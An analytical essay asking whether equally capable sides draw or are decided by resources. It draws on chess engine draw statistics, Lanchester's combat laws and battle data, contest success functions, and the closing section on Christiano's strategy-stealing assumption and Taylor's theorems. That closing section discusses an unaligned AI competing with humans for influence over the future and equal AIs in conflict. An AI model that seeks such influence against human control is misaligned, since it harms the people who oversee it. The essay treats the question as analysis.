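Nobody has proved how chess ends with perfect play, so the case that its rules decide games between equals rests on the results of actual games. The Stockfish project reports in its FAQ that top engines of similar strength draw close to 100% of their games from the starting position or any balanced opening. The draw rate is highest when the engines have plenty of time and powerful hardware.

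Equal strength alone does not produce these draws. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, had Stockfish 15.1 play 17,400 games at three reduced strength settings, always with the same setting on both sides. Draws made up 1.1% of games at the weakest setting, 12.8% at the middle one and 16.2% at the strongest. (A weakened engine's mistakes are partly random and unlike a person's, and the draw rates also changed with the hardware, so only the direction of the trend matters here.)

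Human games show the same trend. Wilhelm Steinitz thought a game should end in a draw with proper play on both sides, according to *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), a chess column in The Spectator. Yet 75% of the games in the 1886 match that made him world champion had a winner. In Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches, fewer than 25% of the slow games did. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* covers 3.9 million slow games between rated players. Draws rose from about 24% to 28% of games after the 2020 release of Stockfish 12, the first version with a neural network. The rise was about as large when the same two players met again with the same colours, and the spread of ratings barely changed. The paper has no data on moves or engine use, so the main reason to attribute the rise to engines is its timing.

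### Seventy years of correspondence finals

The longest record comes from correspondence chess. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines. Jon Edwards, who won its 32nd world championship, wrote in American Chess Magazine's *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) that nobody can compete without one. CCLA, an American correspondence league, lists the results of the first 32 finals, and the ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives those of the 33rd.

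| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 22 | 26% |
| 5th | 1965–68 | 132 | 49 | 37% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 120 | 52 | 43% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 120 | 43 | 36% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 105 | 71 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–13 | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 31st | 2019–22 | 136 | 121 | 89% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 126 | 93% |

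Part of the rise came before engines were useful, but most of it came after the 15th final. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) checked his old games with modern engines and found serious errors in almost all of them.

The last two rows understate how often games are now drawn. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of his 16 games, and The Spectator's column says he seems to have forfeited nearly all of them. The other 120 games had only one ordinary win. Edwards took the title with two wins, one against that player and one against an opponent who apparently entered the wrong move.

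Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, died during the 33rd final. Ten players each gained a win as a result, and every other game was a draw. Those ten shared the title.

The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players because the organisers could not find 17 who were qualified and willing. By August 2026 the players had finished 54% of their games, "unfortunately all in draws!" (Tani 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

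Correspondence players are not exactly equal, and Edwards thinks hardware still matters. He blames the Russian team's poor finish in an Olympiad mainly on sanctions that kept its players from buying fast computers. But three of the ten joint champions in the 33rd final were Russian, and they drew every game except the one against Dronov. Either the shortage did not affect them or the handicap was too small to make them lose a game.

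One of Edwards's draws in the 32nd final might have been a win without the fifty-move rule. He had a blocked position against Sergey Osipov and a slow plan to make Black push a pawn all the way to b3, where he expected his rooks to break through. The pawn reached b5 on move 71. Edwards believed he could force it one square further, but not before the rule let Osipov claim a draw. He tried something else and drew on move 119.

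Nickel reports in *Not all draws are the same* (2025) that by November 2025, draws made up about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments. He was about to start a 78-game tournament to test a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar. A win earns five points, and a draw is scored 2–2 if material is level at the end or 3–1 if one side is ahead. Rutar expects this to make White's first move considerably more valuable, so that a 2–2 draw becomes a success for Black.

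### Why engine championships start from bad positions

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) ends each season with the superfinal, a 100-game match between its two best engines. Because draws hide differences in strength, the organisers start the games from unbalanced openings. The engines play each opening as a game pair, once with each colour.

An opening separates the engines only when it lies near the border between a draw and a win, so that one engine can win with White and hold the draw with Black. If White's advantage is too small, both games are draws, and if it is too large, White wins both games and the pair finishes 1–1.

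The chess news site Chessdom gives these results for the last five superfinals, all of which Stockfish won. Its opponent was Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine usually called Leela, until the newcomer Reckless reached the final in 2026.

| Season | Ended | Opponent | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2023 | Leela | 27 | 50 | 23 | 52–48 |
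| 26 | 2024 | Leela | 31 | 52 | 17 | 57–43 |
| 27 | 2025 | Leela | 35 | 47 | 18 | 58.5–41.5 |
| 28 | 2025 | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 | 57.5–42.5 |
| 29 | 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 59–41 |

Draws between top engines have become rarer as the engines have improved, whereas in correspondence chess they became more common. A wider gap in strength does not explain the change, because Stockfish won the 2018 final against Houdini by 59–41 and later beat Reckless by the same score. The match against Houdini had 78 draws and Houdini won only two games, while Reckless won 23. The most likely reason is that the organisers now choose openings much closer to the border between a draw and a win.

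Season 25 shows that the extra wins come from imposed openings. *Season 25 superfinal statistics* (2023), from My TCEC Experience, a blog that follows the championship game by game, reports that the engines had almost no freedom to choose their openings. Stockfish won nine of the fifty game pairs and Leela won five. The other 36 were tied, and in about half of those each engine won one game.

The last pair, which began from a rare line of the Caro-Kann, was typical of these. Leela won with White, and then Stockfish won with White. In such a pair the starting position decides both games, whichever engine plays White. Two pairs earlier, from a line of the French Defence, Leela won with White and then drew with Black, so that pair did measure a difference in skill.

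Even from these openings, some games reached positions where neither engine could make progress. One season 25 game lasted 379 moves, a TCEC record, and for about 350 of them the engines shuffled their pieces behind locked pawns. Occasionally one of them gave away a pawn, which reset the fifty-move count.

Top engines still often draw when openings are not imposed. ICGA's *WCCC 2023 Valencia* (2023) records 18 draws in the 20 games that four engines had played against each other after ten rounds of the 2023 World Computer Chess Championship. Correspondence players have started to copy TCEC's use of imposed openings. In Uski's thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025), on a computer chess forum, one poster describes a new high-level correspondence event with TCEC-style openings, and an entrant says it is pleasant to play in a tournament where 99% of the games will not be draws.

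### How much advantage decides a game

The *draw margin* is the largest disadvantage from which a side can still draw. Stockfish's developers have measured something close to it using millions of games between versions of their engine.

Chess engines traditionally expressed an advantage in pawns. Stockfish's newer scale is tied to results. According to Stockfish's *WDL model* (the letters stand for win, draw and loss), an evaluation of +1.00 means that the engine would win half of its games from that position against itself. The model turns any evaluation x into three probabilities:

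win(x) = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − x)/s))

loss(x) = win(−x)

draw(x) = 1 − win(x) − loss(x)

The number s sets how quickly draws turn into wins as the advantage grows. In the fit published with Stockfish's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), s is about 0.199 for positions with roughly three quarters of the material still on the board.

At an evaluation of +1.00, the exponent in the first formula is zero, so the better side's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. For its chance of losing, x becomes −1, which makes the exponent 2/0.199, or about 10, and the chance around 1 in 23,000. Nearly all other games are draws. At 0.00 the exponent is about 5 for both sides, so each wins about one game in 152, and 98.7% of games are draws.

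| Evaluation | Better side wins | Draw | Better side loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| +0.25 | 2.3% | 97.5% | 0.2% |
| +0.50 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 0.1% |
| +0.75 | 22% | 78% | under 0.1% |
| +1.00 | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| +1.50 | 92% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| +2.00 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

An advantage of +1.00 wins half the games by definition. In the data, an advantage of +0.50 wins about one game in thirteen, while +1.50 wins more than nine in ten. Between equals, a modest increase in structural advantage can therefore take a player from rarely winning to usually winning. *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations* (Kominek, 2023) gives figures from an earlier version of the model, based on 400 million positions, that show much the same pattern.

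These results come from games between near-equals. Stockfish's *Tweak and update the WDL model* describes a 2024 version of the model that used only games between versions of the engine within about five points of each other on a normalised rating scale. The games were fast, with a minute per side plus 0.6 seconds a move. More time would presumably make the curve steeper still. With perfect players and a perfect evaluation there would be no curve, because the result would change from a certain draw to a certain win at the border.

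White's advantage in the initial position is about 0.2 on Stockfish's scale. Stockfish's model predicts that about 98% of games with that evaluation will be drawn, though its developers fitted it to positions from later in the game.

Larry Kaufman, a developer of the engine Komodo, has looked for rules that would put the game right on the border. In Kaan's thread *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess*, he considers a game in which Black wins all draws but may not castle kingside, and White may not castle queenside. Stockfish rated White's position at exactly +1.00 on his computer, so White would win about half the games and Black would take the draws. (Removing one of White's central pawns and giving White the draws came out about as even.)

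In the model, a +1.00 advantage helps one of two equal engines about as much as a 191-point rating lead would from a neutral start. An engine with that advantage wins half its games and draws the rest, scoring 75%, and the Elo formula predicts the same score for a 191-point lead.

### Other rules and other games

If the rules decide, changing them should change the results. DeepMind's AlphaZero made this easy to test because it learns without human games. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained it on nine altered versions of chess. One had no castling, one made stalemate a win, one let players capture their own pieces, and several changed how pawns move. The program played itself under each set of rules, in 10,000 games at about a second a move and 1,000 at about a minute a move.

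In "torpedo" chess, pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board. This makes them much faster, and more of the games had a winner. Making stalemate a win changed little, although Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, had expected it to produce more decisive games and a bigger advantage for White.

With more time to think, AlphaZero drew more often under every set of rules. The tendency to draw therefore does not depend on any one of the rules tested. It seems to come from features all the versions share, above all that a small material advantage often isn't enough to force checkmate.

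To reduce draws, Kaufman suggests forbidding or penalising repetition, counting stalemate and a bare king as losses, and extending the fifty-move limit. He expects these changes to produce far fewer draws and a much larger advantage for White. He adds that in correspondence chess, even ten times as many decisive games might still be a tiny percentage of the total.

Other games can behave quite differently from chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an early account of AlphaZero, reports 100-game matches in chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

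| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero wins | Draws | AlphaZero losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | 0 | 40 |

AlphaZero was further ahead of its opponent in shogi than in chess, which by itself would reduce the draws. But the weaker side also got its points differently. Stockfish drew 72 chess games and won none, while Elmo won four times as many shogi games as it drew. Shogi players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, so captures do not remove pieces for good, and a game rarely reaches a position where neither side can win.

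The Go match was between closer rivals, and its 60–40 score is almost the same as Stockfish's against Reckless. The komi included a half point, so no game could be drawn. The draw margin is therefore zero, and a one-point mistake can turn a narrow win into a loss.

So equally strong chess engines draw because of the rules of chess. Most games between equally strong shogi or Go engines have a winner, which depends on who moves first, on the komi in Go, and on whose mistake is more serious.

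### From "engines draw" to "chess is a draw"

The draws that persuade most experts would look the same if White had a forced win that no engine can find, because White would keep missing it and the game would still end in a draw.

Games that a program plays against itself are weak evidence here, because both sides have the same blind spots, as they did in Kong and colleagues' Connect Four experiment.

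Stockfish's win-draw-loss model has the same weakness. Its developers fitted it to games between versions of one engine, so a position that Stockfish always draws counts as a draw in the data, even if a perfect player would win it. White could therefore have a win that Stockfish misses, even though White's 0.2 is below the border at 1.0.

Correspondence players share tools, so their games are less independent than they look. Edwards's list of these tools includes a database of positions that other users' computers have already analysed and another that rates every opening move. When two players consult the same engine and databases, their draw may reflect little more than one program's evaluations.

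Games between Stockfish and Leela are better evidence, because the two engines search differently and their networks differ greatly in size. The engines are still not fully independent, since Stockfish's developers have trained its network on data from the Leela project.

A hidden win would probably have to be very long, like the 279-move win in checkers. Stockfish skips most continuations, so it could easily discard a slow plan whose benefit appears a hundred moves later. Edwards's plan against Osipov was like this, although he needed longer than the fifty-move rule allows.

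White's results have declined as play has improved, which is some evidence against a hidden win. White scored 56% in the first correspondence final, 54% in the tenth and 51% in the thirtieth, counting draws as half. Stockfish 16.1 also drew far more of its games against itself from balanced openings than Stockfish 11 did. If better play brought White closer to a win, White's results should eventually improve, so a win that gets easier to find as play improves is unlikely. The evidence is much weaker against a win that depends on one narrow path, where almost-perfect play looks no better than ordinary good play.

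TCEC also gives this view a little support. When an opening gives White a large enough advantage, both engines win with it, often against stubborn defence and over more than a hundred moves. A forced win from the initial position would therefore have to be much harder to find than these wins.

Takizawa's proof for Othello also supports the experts, since it confirmed every prediction it took from the program Edax. But researchers can only check engines this way in games small enough to solve, where there is less for an engine to miss.

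A draw is therefore the best guess for the result of chess under perfect play, though the games supporting it overlap and so provide less evidence than their number suggests. Whether the guess is right hardly matters for two engines that are equal today, since they will draw even if there is a forced win that neither can find. It would matter if one engine found such a win first. That engine would then win regularly until the other found the same line, after which White would win every game.

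## The view that the larger force wins

Chess players start with equal forces, but the sides in most other conflicts don't. If two commanders are equally good, the most obvious remaining difference is the size of their forces. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called superior numbers the most important factor in the outcome of an engagement. He also thought it a serious oversimplification to treat them as the only factor, as Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010) note in *Putting the art before the force*.

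During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester put the idea into equations. M. Osipov published similar ones in Russia in 1915. The equations describe a battle by the size of each force, which shrinks at a rate that depends on the size of the other. They leave out command, which makes them a natural model of a fight in which good command on one side cancels good command on the other.

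### The square law and the linear law

Suppose x soldiers fight y soldiers, all of them armed with guns and in range of each other. In each unit of time, a soldier on the first side puts a enemies out of action, and a soldier on the second side puts b out of action. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dx/dt = −b·y

dy/dt = −a·x

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

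dy/dx = (a·x) / (b·y), so b·y dy = a·x dx.

Integrating both sides shows that the quantity

a·x² − b·y²

stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive, the second side runs out of soldiers first. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness per soldier multiplied by the *square* of its numbers, and this is Lanchester's square law.

If 1,000 soldiers fight 800 equally effective ones, the conserved quantity is 1,000² − 800² = 360,000. When the 800 are gone, the larger side has √360,000 = 600 soldiers left, so it has lost 400 and destroyed twice as many. Its lead grows throughout the fight because it starts with more guns and faces weaker return fire as the smaller side shrinks.

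Lanchester's linear law covers fights in which soldiers can't concentrate their fire. Spearmen in a narrow pass fight a series of duels, and the soldiers waiting behind them don't help. Blind fire into an area gives the same result, because a larger force fires more shots but also puts more targets in the way of the enemy's. The equations are

dx/dt = −b·x·y

dy/dt = −a·x·y

and dividing them gives dy/dx = a/b, which is constant. The conserved quantity is now a·x − b·y. With equal soldiers, the two sides trade losses one for one, and the 1,000 finish with 200.

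| Size of the smaller force | Survivors of the 1,000, square law | Survivors of the 1,000, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 990 | 141 | 10 |
| 900 | 436 | 100 |
| 800 | 600 | 200 |
| 500 | 866 | 500 |

When soldiers are equally effective, the larger force wins under both of Lanchester's laws, however small its lead. Unlike chess, the laws have no draw margin. Only exactly equal forces fail to produce a winner, and both shrink towards zero.

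The two laws also differ in how much quality counts relative to numbers. Under the square law, 1,000 soldiers who are each four times as effective as normal have a strength of 4 × 1,000² = 4,000,000, the same as 2,000 normal soldiers (2,000²). Doubling the numbers therefore offsets four times the quality. Under the linear law, it offsets only twice the quality, so a side with fewer but better machines should prefer a fight in which the other side can't use all of its machines at once.

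### What equal command assumes

Now suppose the force of 800 fights the 1,000 in two groups of 500, one after the other. After the first fight the smaller force has √(800² − 500²) ≈ 624.5 soldiers left, and after the second it has √(624.5² − 500²) ≈ 374. It has destroyed a larger army, although the soldiers on both sides are no better or worse than before. The larger army lost because its commander let the whole enemy force fight half of it at a time.

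Under the linear law, this mistake does not increase the larger force's losses. The 800 beat the first 500 with 300 left, then lose to the second 500, of whom 200 survive, as many as would survive a single battle.

A smaller mistake is enough to cancel a smaller lead. Suppose 1,000 soldiers face 990 under the square law. If the smaller force catches ten of the 1,000 separately from the rest, the larger force still wins, with ten soldiers left. If it catches eleven, the larger force loses. Against 800, the larger force would not lose until 236 of its soldiers were caught separately. "Equal command" therefore has to mean more than equal skill, because when two commanders who make mistakes equally often have forces of almost the same size, the result will depend on who makes a mistake that day.

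Some forces have to divide because they have several places to hold. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) uses Lanchester-type models to divide a force among several battles. A side that can keep its whole force together has an advantage over an equally skilled side that has to divide its force.

The square law also assumes that losses build up gradually. If one side can destroy most of its opponent's force before the opponent shoots back, firing first may matter more than having more guns.

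### Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk

*A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel, 1954) tested the square law on the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945. The battle suited the equations unusually well. About 21,500 Japanese soldiers defended the island, nobody reinforced or withdrew them, and almost none were left at the end. American records gave the number of troops put ashore and the casualties for each day.

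Engel added up the American strength on each of the 36 days and divided the total Japanese losses by that sum. This gave a rate of 0.0106 Japanese soldiers put out of action per day by each American. A similar calculation showed that each Japanese soldier put 0.0544 Americans out of action per day. With these two constants, the equations closely reproduced the daily American strength.

On those figures, a defender was about 5.1 times as effective as an attacker, so the attackers would need to outnumber the defenders by more than √5.1 to 1, or about 2.3 to 1, to win. They had 54,000 troops on the first day, a ratio of 2.5 to 1, and another 19,000 landed within a week.

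Engel judged the fit by eye. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, redid the work by computer and measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect match. The square law scored 0.994, the logarithmic law 0.941, and the linear law 0.903. Under the logarithmic law, each side's losses depend only on its own numbers, as they might in an epidemic.

This is much weaker support than it looks, because no daily record of Japanese losses exists. Each law could be fitted using whatever Japanese decline suited it, provided the numbers started at 21,500 and ended near zero. Stymfal found that a wide range of in-between laws also scored above 0.99. He also reports that Robert Samz reran Engel's test in 1972 with a different schedule for the first day's landings, and the square law fitted just as well.

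Researchers have daily figures for both sides in two other battles of the Second World War, the Ardennes and Kursk, and the square law fits them poorly. Bracken found support for the linear law in ten days of the Ardennes fighting. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) extended his analysis to the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, tried all three laws on both battles. None fitted well, and none fitted consistently better than the others.

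The fit improves if researchers count only the troops who were fighting on a given day, as Dinges (2001) did in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*. In a later paper by Lucas and Dinges, as reported by Pincombe and colleagues, R² was 0.62 for the linear law, 0.54 for the logarithmic law and 0.29 for the square law. Splitting the battle into four phases, such as the German attack on prepared defences and the German withdrawal, raised all three to about 0.8. But Lucas and Dinges also got 0.8 by assuming average losses throughout each phase, without using the size of either army.

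Pincombe and colleagues tested the square law more directly on the Kursk data. They found that the ratio of Soviet to German losses was higher on days when the ratio of Soviet to German troops was higher, with a correlation of 0.70. The square law predicts that the loss ratio should have been lower on those days.

L. R. Speight offered one possible explanation, that commanders work out in advance how many troops a task will need and send more where they expect heavier losses. Expected losses would then determine troop numbers, rather than troop numbers determining losses. Pincombe and colleagues accept that commanders do this but doubt that it produced the pattern. They also found that, from the fourth day of the battle onwards, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers fighting. This problem seems more basic, because Lanchester's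 equations are about gunfire, and the number of soldiers at Kursk was a poor guide to how much firing took place.

The battle data don't support the square law, but they aren't a clean test of it, because generals chose the size of each force and changed their plans from day to day. A better test would fix the sizes in advance and remove the generals' decisions.

### A video game, ants and drones

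Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023), in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, ran tests of this kind in Age of Empires II, a strategy game in which the computer can control the armies. *Ant warfare*, their short article for general readers, describes battles between nine strong soldiers, called Teutonic Knights, and growing numbers of weaker Two-Handed Swordsmen. The nine knights could defeat up to 50 swordsmen on open ground and up to 70 on maps broken up by water.

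The water forced the swordsmen through gaps, so fewer of them could reach a knight at once. This moved the fight from the conditions of Lanchester's square law towards those of his linear law, under which numbers count for less. Nobody had programmed either law into the game.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with real ants. An Australian meat ant always wins a duel against the much smaller Argentine ant. Twenty meat ants fought up to 200 Argentine ants in plastic containers, some bare and some with narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. Fewer meat ants died in the containers with strips.

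These experiments are better evidence than Kursk because the researchers set the numbers and no commander could adjust them. They support Lanchester's main idea, that numbers matter more when everyone can reach everyone else. They don't show that strength grows with the square of numbers, since that would require measuring how fast each side lost soldiers.

Larger groups can also be harder to coordinate. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reviews studies of conflict between animal groups and finds that the larger group wins with few exceptions, one of which is the vervet monkey. Larger vervet groups spread out over more ground, and the more spread-out groups won fewer encounters. In the paper's mathematical model, the cost of coordinating a larger group can cancel the advantage of its size. The same problem could arise between two equally capable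 AIs, because the one with more machines would find them harder to coordinate.

Drone swarms seem to be the closest thing yet to Lanchester's identical soldiers, but recent work on them mostly assumes a law of losses instead of testing one. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) plans the drones' paths by treating losses as smooth averages, then replays those paths many times while removing individual drones at random. This checks whether the averages fairly summarize the random losses, but both versions assume the same rule for losses. The paper argues that flying real drones wouldn't help much if a program still decided which ones to count as destroyed, and it calls for models based on measured losses.

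*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulates a red swarm heading for a valuable target and a blue swarm defending it. The blue drones fly straight at the middle of the red swarm, and the red drones try to fly around them. Each side can destroy the other's drones, but red could also succeed by getting past the defenders without outnumbering them or wearing them down. Lanchester's equations do not account for that kind of success.

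### How much a lead is worth

Lanchester's equations make the larger of two equally effective forces certain to win. Economists use a more flexible formula, the *contest success function*, which turns the resources on each side into a probability. If the two sides commit x and y, the first side's chance of winning is

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m).

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, traces this form to the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying. It also applies to lawsuits, elections and wars. Equal resources always give each side a half. The number m determines what happens when the resources aren't equal:

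| m | 1% more resources | 25% more | Twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 52.8% | 58.6% |
| 1 | 50.2% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 50.5% | 61.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 51.2% | 75.3% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 90.3% | 99.9% |
| no limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When m is 1, a side with 25% more resources wins only slightly more often than it loses. When m is 10, it wins nine times out of ten. Lanchester's equations are the limit as m grows without bound, as Hirshleifer points out, because even the smallest lead then decides everything. (The formula can also describe how the sides divide a prize, with p as a share instead of a chance.)

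One can think of m as a measure of how little luck matters. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, explains that the formula follows if each side's performance is its resources multiplied by a suitable random factor. The less that factor varies, the higher m is. If superhuman players leave less to luck than people do, m should be higher for them and a small lead in resources should help more. This is a guess, because such players have never fought a war from which m could be estimated.

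Hirshleifer also proposed a version that depends on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − y))).

This is the Elo formula with resources in place of ratings, and k plays the same role as m. Under the ratio version, 1,000 against 800 is the same contest as 10 against 8. Under the difference version, the larger contest is far more lopsided because the lead is 200 instead of 2. Hirshleifer thought the ratio version suited a uniform battlefield where both sides are fully informed and their weapons stay effective. He preferred the difference version where there are places to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired.

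The choice between the ratio and difference versions affects whether the two sides arm at all. Under the ratio version, if neither side has committed anything, the first to commit even a tiny amount goes from half the prize to all of it, so disarmament can't last. Under the difference version, a tiny commitment brings only a tiny gain, and both sides may do best by committing nothing. Hwang writes that there is no consensus on which version is better.

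Small differences can also add up over repeated contests. In *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000), winning one round helps a side win the next, and one side is likely to end up dominant unless m, which measures how strongly an advantage in force affects the outcome, is fairly low.

None of these formulas includes a draw, and that could matter more than the value of m. With a high m, a 10% lead might win most of the time, but in a contest more like chess it might make almost no difference because it falls inside the draw margin.

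### Biddle's objection

*Military Power* (2004), by the military analyst and academic Stephen Biddle, makes the best-known case against predicting victory by counting soldiers. Biddle sorted explanations of victory into those based on numbers, technology, and *force employment*, his term for how an army uses what it has. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he found that people who build mathematical models of combat usually hold force employment constant or leave it out, because they think nobody can measure it. He also found no empirical support for Lanchester's theory or for the old rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength.

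Biddle's own theory starts from firepower. By 1914 guns had become so deadly that large groups of soldiers advancing in the open were killed. Armies learned to survive by using cover, spreading out, pinning the enemy down with fire, moving in small independent units, keeping reserves and defending in depth. Biddle calls this the *modern system*. An army that hasn't mastered it loses its soldiers before their numbers can make a difference, so a large lead in numbers can be decisive in one war and nearly worthless in another.

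He offers evidence against the alternatives. The usual measures of national military strength predict the winner no better than a coin toss. Before the 1991 Gulf War, analysts used computer models, history and professional judgement to forecast American casualties, and most of their estimates were more than ten times too high.

To test the theory, Biddle chose three battles that seemed to favour explanations based on numbers or technology: the German breakthrough on the Somme in 1918, the failed British attack out of Normandy in Operation Goodwood in 1944, and the Gulf War. He then used statistics and computer simulation. The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation* concludes that his theory did better than its rivals in every test. According to a 2005 review of *Military Power*, Biddle claims only that force employment matters about as much as numbers and technology. He admits that past predictions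 based on force employment have also been poor.

Biddle's objection is strong for human armies but much weaker for two equally capable AIs. They would use their forces equally well, so force employment would favor neither side, just as skill favors neither of two equal chess engines. Biddle's own theory partly supports this reply, since he argues that greater numbers don't help an army that can't keep its soldiers alive, and neither AI would have that problem more than the other.

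The reply restores the importance of numbers but not the square law. The square law assumes that all the soldiers can see and shoot each other, which the modern system is meant to prevent. Two players who had mastered that system might fight something closer to a series of small, separate engagements, in which the 1,000 would beat the 800 but lose most of their own force. Kursk is at least consistent with this, since of the three laws, the square law fitted that battle worst.

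The reply also works much better for large leads than for small ones. Equally skilled commanders can still make different mistakes, and when the forces are nearly the same size, a slight mistake is enough to reverse the result. A force with twice the enemy's numbers can survive much larger mistakes. Even under the square law, where dividing a force does the most harm, it could split into three equal parts, have the enemy fight them one at a time, and still win.

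## The view that equal ability gives shares in proportion to resources

Under Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, equally capable sides get influence in proportion to their resources, whereas under Lanchester's equations the larger force wins everything, however small its lead. Christiano's 2019 essay starts with an unaligned AI that controls 1% of the world's resources and humans who control the other 99%. If the humans have aligned AI that is just as capable, he argues, they can hope to end up with at least 99% of the influence over the long-run future, on average.

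The humans could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. Whatever the AI does to gain influence, each group could do something equivalent. All 100 players would then have the same resources, the same ability and equally good plans, so each should expect 1% of the result.

The *strategy-stealing assumption*, as Christiano states it, is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of *flexible influence*. Influence is flexible if its owner can decide later how to use it, as with money or computers but not a planet already turned into paperclips. Humans need flexible influence because they don't yet know what they will want in the long run.

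Christiano finds the premise most plausible for gathering resources. An aligned AI can run a business exactly as an unaligned one would, except that the profits go into a different bank account. Both sides can also benefit from favouring partners who share their values, but the side with more potential partners benefits more. A majority can therefore use a minority's strategy of this kind, though the reverse isn't always true.

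Christiano expects an aligned AI to find good strategies the same way its rival does, by working out the same facts about how to gain influence, so nobody has to watch the rival and imitate it. The Hex proof that gave the assumption its name doesn't apply to Christiano's contest, because that contest has many players, no turns and a prize they can divide.

### Taylor's theorems

He relies on mathematics by the researcher Jessica Taylor. In her model, n players choose their actions at the same time and divide a prize of size 1. The result may also depend on some fact about the world that they don't know. No share can be negative and the shares add up to 1, so she calls this a *unit-sum* game. (Subtracting 1/n from every share turns it into a zero-sum game.) The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players exchange actions, they exchange shares. Players in the same coalition can plan together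 and choose their actions at random.

Let k be a whole number above 1. Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can get at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average by copying the other players, if it knows how they choose their actions.

Suppose 80 players out of 100 face a united coalition of 20, so that k is 5. The 80 divide into four groups of 20, and each group independently chooses its actions with the same probabilities as the rival. By symmetry, all five groups of 20 expect the same share. Five equal shares can't add up to more than 1, so the rival expects at most a fifth, and the 80 get the rest. The argument holds whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. If the rival has a better idea of that fact, this affects how it plays, and the groups that copy its play benefit equally.

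With two coalitions of equal size, k is 2, and either can get half by copying whatever the other does. For equal rivals, this would settle only the average share, which is half whether they divide the prize evenly or toss a coin for all of it.

Taylor also proved that a majority can sometimes do far better than its share of the players. For example, suppose 100 players each pick a number from 1 to 100, and those who picked the most popular number split the prize. A coalition of 51 draws a number at random and all its members pick it, which guarantees that it is the most popular. Each of the other 49 players has one chance in 100 of guessing it, so together they expect less than 1% of the prize. With more numbers to choose from, they expect even less.

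51% of the players can take more than 99% of the prize, even though the rules are symmetric and nobody plays badly. A proportional share is roughly the least a majority should accept if it is large enough to copy its rival many times over, but a minority has no such protection.

The coalition of 51 depends on keeping its number secret, and Taylor points out that a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Copying is less exposed to spying, because each group has to keep its secrets among only as many players as its rival has.

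She also saw a difficulty in applying the model. What a player should do to gain resources depends on where it is and what it already has, so copying a rival means working out how the rival turns its circumstances into a plan and then applying the same method to different circumstances. Taylor did not explain how to do that.

### How a majority can lose

Copying protects a majority less well when the rival's size doesn't divide evenly into its own:

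| Majority's share of the players | Average share it can secure by copying |
|---|---|
| 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 66.7% |
| 85% | 83.3% |
| 99% | 99% |

A five-player game shows that a coalition with 60% of the players may get no more than half. Each player picks red or blue. Everyone who picked the more popular colour pays 1, and those who picked the other colour divide the money equally. If all five pick the same colour, nobody pays. Three players form a coalition against the other two, one of whom picks red and the other blue.

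| The trio picks | Trio's total | Pair's total |
|---|---|---|
| three of one colour | −3 | +3 |
| two of one colour, one of the other | −0.5 | +0.5 |

If the trio picks three blues, the pair's red player collects 4 and their partner pays 1. If the trio picks two blues and a red, three blue players pay 1 each and two red players collect 1.5 each, so the trio receives 1.5 and pays 2. The trio loses either way, even if it sees the pair's choices first.

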